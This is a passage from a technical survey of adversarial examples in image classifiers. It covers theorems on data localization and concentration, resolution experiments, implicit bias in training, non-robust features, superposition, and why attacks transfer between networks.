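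The estimates so far concern classifiers that make some errors on ordinary images. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also covers perfect classifiers, but it guarantees nothing if a class's images occupy a small enough volume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that robustness requires this kind of concentration, in which nearly all of a distribution's probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed the property localization, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

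A class of images can be localized and also show concentration of measure. For example, a class spread evenly over a small cube inside the cube of all images is localized because its volume is tiny, and it shows concentration of measure, as any evenly filled high-dimensional cube does. But a classifier can place its boundary outside the small cube, where the class has no images.

The proof that localization is necessary uses the Euclidean norm and scales the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Let A be the region that a classifier assigns to some class. An image in A is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A, so the safe images lie in the core that remains after removing a layer of thickness ε from the edge of A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, this core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. For n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, this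 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the classifier is robust, the core must contain nearly all the images of at least one class. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, so a class can be safe only if its images avoid almost all of the volume. This is close to Shafahi and colleagues' argument in reverse.

Localization isn't enough, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k has a region S_k that holds all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's region. Under these conditions, some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of images under attacks of size ε. It assigns an input to class k if the input is within ε of S_k and of no other region. If a cat picture lies inside the cat region and more than 2ε from every other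 region, any allowed change leaves it within ε of the cat region and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

The proof relies only on the separation between classes. It doesn't use the small volume of the regions, which is a property that well-separated classes have in high dimension. Whether real classes are far enough apart relative to the perturbation budget has to be measured separately. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to learn the regions from examples.

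Pal and colleagues show with an example that even a high-dimensional sphere permits a robust classifier. One class sits within 0.1 of a chosen point on the sphere and grows denser without limit towards it, and the other spreads evenly over the rest. A flat cut around the small cap separates the classes robustly because almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 away from the chosen point. The inevitability bound does not guarantee adversarial examples here because the density of the first class has no maximum.

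The inference that natural images must be localized, meaning concentrated in a small fraction of the space of possible images, depends on the premise that people classify them robustly. It is weaker for attackers who may change a few values by any amount, the case the 2024 paper covers. The upper limit on volume there is C·exp(−k²/n), where C is a constant of at least 1, k is the number of values the attacker may change, and n is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit rules out very little unless k is well above 55. People's ability to ignore a few altered pixels is therefore almost no evidence that natural images occupy a small volume.

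### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localization directly. They used three collections of high-resolution images: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each picture. They shrank each image to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same.

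For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. A class whose λ stays above zero as n grows is localized, because its volume is e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from about 45% of a colour value's full range to about 5%. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

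With these values, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist until the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, this threshold is about 0.25, equivalent to changing a typical value by half its range. Successful attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared change of only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the bound gives no information about distortions that small.

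The volume estimates are rough. A box has zero volume unless the class has more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 images per class, while a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. The researchers therefore made 100 versions of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which they describe as a numerical device that doesn't faithfully sample the class. The resulting 30,000 images per class barely exceed the number of dimensions. A box fitted to so few images is too thin in its narrowest directions, and the shortage gets worse as resolution rises, so the increase in λ may be partly an artefact. However, the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous amount for the bound to be useful.

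Most of the shrinkage is also common to all the images in a collection. The λ of the whole VegSeed dataset rose from 0.43 to 2.31, just below the class average. Images occupy very little of the space of possible pixel values, but this does not show that one class lies far from another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test the separation condition on real image distributions.

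### Are high-resolution images easier to attack?

They instead attacked trained networks, combining four architectures with four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and removal of noise from the input. Each combination had a separate network for each of four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and each of the three datasets, for a total of 192. For every network, they searched for the smallest change that fooled it on each image, and recorded the mean squared distortion that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

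For the most robust network at each resolution, this distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB between the lowest and the highest resolution. Their conclusion that larger images are easier to attack rests on this measure. But mean squared distortion is an average over all the colour values, and a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many of them as a 64 × 64 image. The Euclidean length of the whole change is the square root of the mean squared distortion times the number of values, and it often moves the other way:

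| Dataset and network | Mean squared distortion, 64 × 64 | Mean squared distortion, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP-based, ordinary training | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |
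| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

As resolution increased, the ℓ2 length of the attack rose for every combination of architecture and treatment on VegSeed and Food-30, but fell for seven of the sixteen on ResynthDB. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would therefore usually find larger images harder to attack, except in the task of recognising image generators, which probably depends on faint traces in fine detail. Relative to the ℓ2 length of the image, the attack shrank in every case. The image's length grows about 6.25 times between these resolutions, while the length of the attack on the CLIP-based classifier only doubles.

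That classifier is also not well suited to testing the effect of dimension. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder that accepts only 224 × 224 pixels, so it first resizes every picture to that size. The learned part therefore always receives 150,528 values, whatever the original resolution.

### What is left of the claim about any classifier

The theorems are correct, but they guarantee very little vulnerability for real images at the usual perturbation budgets. For classifiers with a few per cent of clean error, measured concentration adds about one percentage point of failures on CIFAR-10. For perfect classifiers, the cube theorem gives no guarantee on any of the three datasets that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured. The smooth-generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives a figure for CIFAR-10, but for changes several times larger than the common ℓ2 budget. The weakness of these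 guarantees doesn't prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs.

The number of pixels alone can't explain why the distortion per colour value falls. Shafahi and colleagues' averaging argument for enlarged digits also applies here. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average them down to 64 × 64 and use a network trained at that size, and an attacker would need at least as much distortion per value as at 64 × 64. (The researchers shrank their images by interpolation, which differs slightly from block averaging.) This classifier would lose any accuracy that the finer detail provides, but it would avoid the loss of robustness that the trained networks showed, so that loss must come from how they use the extra detail.

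## Does ordinary training pick a fragile network when a robust one exists?

The quadratic network trained on the two spheres moved away from a perfect solution even when it started at one. That was one small network on artificial data, but since 2022 researchers have proved that ordinary training leads other simple networks to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist. Earlier work had found that networks are fragile before training begins.

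### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights. Take a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of k neurons between the input and the output. Neuron j multiplies the input values by its own list of weights wⱼ, adds up the products and applies an activation function ψ to the total. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is

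f(x) = ( a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x) ) / √k

and its sign decides between two classes. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wⱼ is a random vector of length about 1. The input x has d values of size about 1, so its length is about √d.

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to x, so each total wⱼ·x is only about 1 in size. The k terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √k, and the division reduces it to about 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is also a sum of k vectors with random signs, so its length is about 1 by the same reasoning. If the output is about 1 and changes by about 1 per unit of distance, a step of length about 1 along the gradient can flip its sign. For a wide ReLU network, a step of length 2 is enough about 95% of the time. That is less than 4% of the length of an input with 3,072 values.

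This works only if the slope stays roughly the same along the way. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that it does over distances much shorter than √d. They present this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are fragile because they are close to linear. They add that for ReLU networks, a single direction would work for every input.

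*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for networks whose layers shrink rapidly. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then relaxed the limits on width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) showed that small adversarial changes also exist for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that even smaller changes exist and how to find them. In the table, ‖x‖ is the length of the input, d is the number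 of values in it, and c is the number of channels, or values at each position.

| Work | Random network | Length of the change | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors | gradient descent in small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, width less than exponential in d; with ReLU, also wider than the input | about ‖x‖/√d | one gradient step |
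| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no exponential gap between widths | about ‖x‖/√d | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | general activations, no limit on width | about ‖x‖/√d | a step along the gradient |
| Daniely | convolutional; ReLU at fixed depth, or odd activations at any depth | about ‖x‖/√c, less for typical inputs | no method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth, channels that grow little between layers | about ‖x‖/√d | one gradient step |

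Daniely's proof applies concentration of measure to the weights instead of the images. Rotating the input has the same effect on the output as redrawing the random weights of the first layer. With an odd activation, one for which ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), the output is positive on half of all rotated versions of x and negative on the other half. Almost every rotated version is then close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The guarantee depends on the number of channels. With four or fewer, the change it allows is longer than the input itself, so the proof doesn't show that small changes can fool a network on colour photographs, which have three.

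Daniely and Mehalel's theorem gives a distance within a constant factor of the shortest possible, and the gradient step works with probability at least 95%. The theorem excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and it requires the number of channels to be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. Image networks usually fit these conditions poorly, because their first layer turns three colour channels into dozens.

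Daniely and Schacham stress that these results hold for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. The fragility comes from the network, whereas in the 2018 impossibility proofs it came from the data. But a network with random weights also classifies at random, and its output is small because its weights are unrelated to the input. If a single weight vector of length 1 pointed in the same direction as the input x, the weighted sum would be √d, and an attacker would need a change of length √d to cancel it. Training aligns weights with the data, so a network that is fragile before training need not be fragile afterward.

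In a small test, Daniely and Schacham scaled each MNIST image to a length of 28 and trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The theory for networks with random weights predicts a distance of about 1, so these trained networks were fragile on a similar scale.

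### Which solution does training select?

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to arrive at particular ones even when the training objective doesn't favor them. This tendency is called *implicit bias*. Researchers have mostly studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new data.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used it to explain fragility. They relied on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights of a two-layer ReLU network grow without limit, but their proportions settle towards a solution of

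minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ is the list of all weights and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The limit must satisfy the *KKT conditions*, which every well-behaved optimum satisfies but which some other points satisfy too. In words, training looks for the smallest weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

For a linear classifier, this places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In a network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples. Vardi and colleagues show this with d training examples. Each has one non-zero value, √d, in a different position, and half are labelled +1 and half −1. If d is 10,000, the non-zero value is 100, and we can compare two networks that each have one neuron per example.

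- In the robust network, each neuron has a weight of 0.02 on its own example's position and a bias of −1, a constant added to its total. Its own example gives 2 − 1 = 1, and every other example gives −1, which ReLU turns into zero.
- In the fragile network, each neuron has a weight of 0.01 and no bias. Its own example again gives 1, and every other example gives exactly zero.

Both networks correctly output +1 or −1 on every example. The sum of squared weights and biases is about half as large in the fragile network, so it is the better solution by the criterion that training follows. Adding 0.04 to a positive example in each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative examples makes a change of length only 2.8. In the fragile network, each negative neuron then responds with 0.0004, and together they subtract 2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. In the robust network, the biases keep these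 neurons off, and no change shorter than 50 can flip the sign.

The general theorem covers training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For such data, there is a robust network that can be fooled only by changes whose length is at least a fixed fraction of √d. But if neither class is a vanishing share of the data, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width or starting weights, can be made to misclassify each of the m training examples by a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m). The attacker adds or subtracts the same vector for every example, and that vector is proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones.

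The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues went beyond this limit in experiments on random points with random labels, using up to about 32,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is far longer than anyone trains a practical network.

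### Clustered data and new examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test data and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters around nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and all the points in a cluster have the same label. A network with one neuron per cluster classifies new points correctly with high probability, and an attacker needs a change longer than √d/8 to flip its answer.

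The trained network is also accurate on new points, but if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips its answer on nearly all of those points. An attacker can combine many small effects because the trained network is sensitive to all k centres, whereas the robust network is sensitive only to the centre of the point's own cluster. With very tight clusters, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate and far more robust than the trained network.

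The adversarial change depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular training examples, so it works on every network that training could reach from any typical sample of the data. This is one possible explanation for why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples partly transferred between networks trained on different images.

The effect is modest unless there are many clusters. Relative to √d, the attack shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so 100 clusters make it about ten times shorter, ignoring the theorem's constants. The clusters must also be tight. With ten perpendicular centres in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem's conditions allow each coordinate a standard deviation of at most about 0.017 within a cluster, while the centres' coordinates are about 1 in size. A linear classifier can separate the classes in such data almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that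 the result also holds for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would succeed.

### Directions that the data never use

The attacks in these two theorems point along sums of training examples or cluster centres. Other attacks use directions in which the data do not vary. Melamed and colleagues (2023) study data confined to a low-dimensional linear subspace of the input space in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They start from standard random weights and train only the first layer.

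Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so training never changes the part of each weight vector perpendicular to it. If the data occupy 100 of 3,072 dimensions, about 97% of the squared length of each initial weight vector lies in the other 2,972, where the weights keep their random starting values. The network therefore keeps much of its original random slope in directions outside the subspace, and an attacker can exploit that slope as in an untrained network.

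This weakness is avoidable. Projecting every input onto the data's subspace first, much as in Fawzi and colleagues' construction, would prevent the attack. Smaller initial weights would leave less random slope in the unused directions. Weight decay would also reduce that slope, because it shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and nothing in the data would rebuild them in those directions. Real images vary at least a little in almost every direction, so describing some directions as unused is at best an approximation for them.

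Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a similar process for curved data. They suppose that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the class boundary forms in two phases. The boundary starts with a random orientation and moves, usually quickly, until it lies close to the whole surface. It then develops, usually slowly, shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training example on the correct side. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving a short distance off the surface. Such a change would look like noise, as many adversarial changes do, rather than like the target class. Shamir and Melamed report that experiments on synthetic and natural images support this account.

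Directions that the data leaves unused can't explain every adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the two spheres themselves, where all the data lies. The clusters Frei and colleagues studied spread in every direction, yet training still produces a fragile network.

Adding random noise to training images makes the data vary in every direction, so it might help if untrained directions were the main problem for photographs. Sutton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and even strong noise did little to reduce vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The test isn't decisive, because noise spread over 3,072 dimensions moves an image only slightly in any one of them.

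### Changing the activation or the training

In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the fragile network fails because 5,000 tiny responses add up to 2. If each neuron squares its response, its own training example still gives 1, but a response of 0.0004 becomes 0.00000016, and 5,000 of these add up to only 0.0008. The attack no longer works, and the shortest successful attack has a length of about 71. The weights are the same as before, so the network was fragile because they were combined with ReLU. This calculation doesn't show which weights training would choose with the new activation. Min and Vidal (2024) addressed that problem and found that changing the activation function can yield robustness.

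Adversarial training changes which solutions count as fitting the data. With a budget of 10 in the same example, the fragile network would fail on every attacked training example, so training could not settle on it. The robust network would still succeed. This does not prove that gradient descent would find the robust network, and Bubeck and colleagues describe the theory of adversarial training as an open challenge. They note that training against one-step attacks produces networks that resist those attacks but still fail against multi-step attacks. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li as one proposed explanation.

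### From two layers to deep networks

The theorem about small weights also covers deeper ReLU networks, as long as multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output. The proofs of fragility cover only networks with one hidden layer, because they work out what the KKT conditions imply for that case. In a deeper network, later layers receive features that training has changed, and these are not guaranteed to be nearly perpendicular or to form tight clusters. The proofs also describe the limit of endless training with infinitely small steps, whereas practical training stops early and takes finite steps.

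For deep networks, the evidence that training matters is experimental. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to make a CIFAR-10 network far more robust without changing its architecture. But the network still failed on more than half of the attacked images. The two-layer theorems can't show whether better weights in the same architecture would have avoided those failures.

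## Does the way networks encode features make them vulnerable?

Besides implicit bias, researchers have examined how a trained network encodes its input. Different researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input, the packing of many patterns into few dimensions, the loss of information between input and output, or the vast range of inputs that a network assigns to each class.

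### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image, and *non-robust* if it doesn't.

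The shape of a cat's ears might be a robust feature. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might predict "cat" just as well, but an attacker could reverse it with a small change. Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

To test whether adversarial changes really contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which nothing else could teach the right answer.

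1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a different one.
3. They changed the image slightly so that the network put it in the target class.
4. They relabelled the image as the target class.
5. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

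The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on it classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. With random targets, the changes might have added a trace of the target's visible features, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy this way. Under the fixed rule, a picture's visible content consistently points to the wrong label. If every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from ears and whiskers will call real cats dogs and score close to zero, so a network that reached 43.7% must have learned from the small changes.

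Adversarial changes therefore contain information about the target class that also helps classify ordinary photographs. This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks designed for the original network.

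A classifier can be accurate without using non-robust features. In the 10,000-dimensional example of Vardi and colleagues, one such feature is the sum of the positions that belong to positive examples minus the sum of the others. It predicts every training label, but a change of length just over 1 reverses it. There is also a network for the same data that resists changes of up to 50, because it relies on something else. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

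### Adversarial examples that use no such features

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that vulnerability could also have other causes, and cited adversarial examples made by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues call such examples *adversarial bugs* and measure how common they are.

They made bugs on purpose by attacking one network while requiring a group of separately trained networks to keep giving the original answer. With a budget of 16/255, they fooled the target network on 98.1% of test images. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with normal attacks, the new network scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, roughly as in the original study. With bugs, it scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

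Bugs are also easier to disrupt than normal adversarial examples. When the researchers applied the mild crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct class, while 95.1% of normal adversarial examples kept their wrong class.

To find out how many bugs a normal attack produces, they compared the average output of four other networks before and after each successful change, then divided the difference by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the change barely affected the other networks' output, and a score of 1 means that their output changed as much as it would between, say, a real cat and a real truck. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

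| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks use bugs when the perturbation budget is too small to reverse a feature. At 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network uses features. But the table covers only the examples the attack happens to find, so it doesn't rule out the other kind. The deliberate search found a bug for nearly every image at 16/255, so a network that stopped using non-robust features might still have many adversarial examples.

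The score also counts whatever transfers between networks as a feature of the data, so if training produced the same flaw in every network, that flaw would count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues themselves think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum.

Still, the two kinds respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware training optimizes the weights so that the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it more than halved the share of bugs and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 3/255, robust accuracy was only 7.5%. The average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate features was 0.013 with or without the method, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

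Removing non-robust features from the data has worked less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose images retained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a noticeably more robust network, which they took as evidence that vulnerability comes from the dataset. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network had 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%.

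Crawford and colleagues traced the failure to the return of non-robust features. They used the new network to build a second dataset by the same method, and its images resembled those made with an ordinary network. A training set can't determine which features a network extracts from it, so cleaning the data is not enough.

### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network represents an input as a fixed number of values, say m. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so encoding more than m features, which is called *superposition*, requires some directions to overlap. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, which usually keeps the total interference between overlapping features small. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attacker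 could design inputs that make this interference large.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the strengths of the features in an input. The layer stores the single point h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's arrow. Because vᵢ·vⱼ = −1/2 for any two different arrows, the reading for the first feature is

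v₁·h = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

Raising any feature by 1 therefore lowers the readings of the other two by 1/2. If the first feature has strength 1 and the others are absent, an attacker can add 0.2 to each of the others and cut the first reading to 0.8 without touching the first feature. The most efficient attack changes all three features, so that a change of length ε moves the first reading by √(1 + ¼ + ¼)·ε, or 1.22ε, instead of ε.

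If k features spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the same calculation gives a factor of √(k/m). ResNet-18, a common image network, uses 512 values to classify images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the factor is about 1.4, far too small to explain imperceptible attacks by itself. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the errors grow because an attacker can exploit the overlaps again at every layer.

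Overlap doesn't always cause mistakes. If the network only has to identify the strongest of the three features, it compares their readings. The first reading minus the second is 1.5(x₁ − x₂), so the interference cancels and the answer is always right.

This no longer holds with a fourth feature. If four arrows are spaced 90° apart in the plane, the first and third are opposites, as are the second and fourth, so the first two readings become x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. For strengths of 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, the network correctly picks the first feature. Suppose the first strength then falls by 0.035 and the second and third each rise by 0.035. The first feature is still the strongest, at 0.565 against 0.535 for the second, but its reading is only 0.530 because the third feature's strength is subtracted. The second feature's reading is 0.535, so the network picks the second.

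### Experiments that vary the overlap

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on an artificial task of the same kind. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input into m values and then scores the classes. The correct answer is easy to recompute after an attack, so the researchers could discard any attack that changed it.

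When m equalled k, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight with m fixed at 2, and from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty with m fixed at 5. In this task, crowding the classes together is enough to make the network vulnerable.

The researchers also report that the attacks projected gradient descent finds are almost parallel to the direction their theory predicts, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and in a linear network the attack would follow that gradient whether or not the features overlapped.

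Gorton and Lewis used a network that compresses 100 features into 20 values and reconstructs them. Networks like this encode more features when each one appears less often, so changing the frequency changes the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack. The researchers also found that adversarial training made the networks encode fewer features per dimension. In the one pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network.

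### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so the evidence from such networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues looked only at the final layer, where each class has a known weight vector. They trained vision transformers, a standard type of image network, with a narrow layer of m values just before the class scores.

An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the network's scores for other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". The overlaps between class vectors predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects averaged 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The correlation also fell with width in two other architectures. Strong weight decay raised it even without a narrow layer, because the network then used only a few of its dimensions.

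But widening the layer did not make the network robust to attacks. The average overlap between class vectors fell from 0.61 at m = 2 to 0.12 at m = 10, while accuracy under attacks of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this contrast that vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. Because reducing the overlap between class vectors helped so little against attacks, that overlap was not the main reason these networks were vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers may have been the main reason, but the experiment did not control it. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

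Gorton and Lewis tried to measure superposition in the inner layers of ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately than ordinary ones, which suggests less superposition. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features.

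Neither result distinguishes the superposition explanation from that of Ilyas and colleagues. A network that had stopped using non-robust features would have fewer features to encode, so its activations would probably be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. A decisive test would require changing superposition directly in a real network, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method exists for doing this.

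### Why attacks transfer between networks

In the linear model, the best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack, even though their weights differ.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, training several networks from different random starts. When evidence for each class appeared independently, each network arranged the classes in its own way, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When classes appeared in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

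Shared features don't fully explain why attacks transfer, because two networks can learn the same features and still resist each other's attacks if they arrange those features differently. Class arrangements can't explain every case of transfer either. When the researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on about 15 million images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the classes about evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks transfer between such networks, the cause must be in an earlier layer or somewhere else.

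### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, compare a network's robustness with that of the best possible classifier for the same task. They measure robustness by the smallest change to the input that alters a classifier's output, and show that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best classifier's, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is 1/55.

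The idea that compression necessarily makes classifiers fragile goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019). A digit classifier, for example, reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. *Trust but Verify* (2019), which presents a later version of the argument, illustrates this reduction as a projection, like the shadow of a solid object on a wall. A small change in the pixel values can move the projection from one class's region into another's.

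A simple case shows where a factor of √d can come from. Suppose each input has d values, all +1 in one class and all −1 in the other. Classifying by the sum of the values or by the first value alone is equally accurate on clean inputs, but the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary has length √d for the sum and 1 for the single value.

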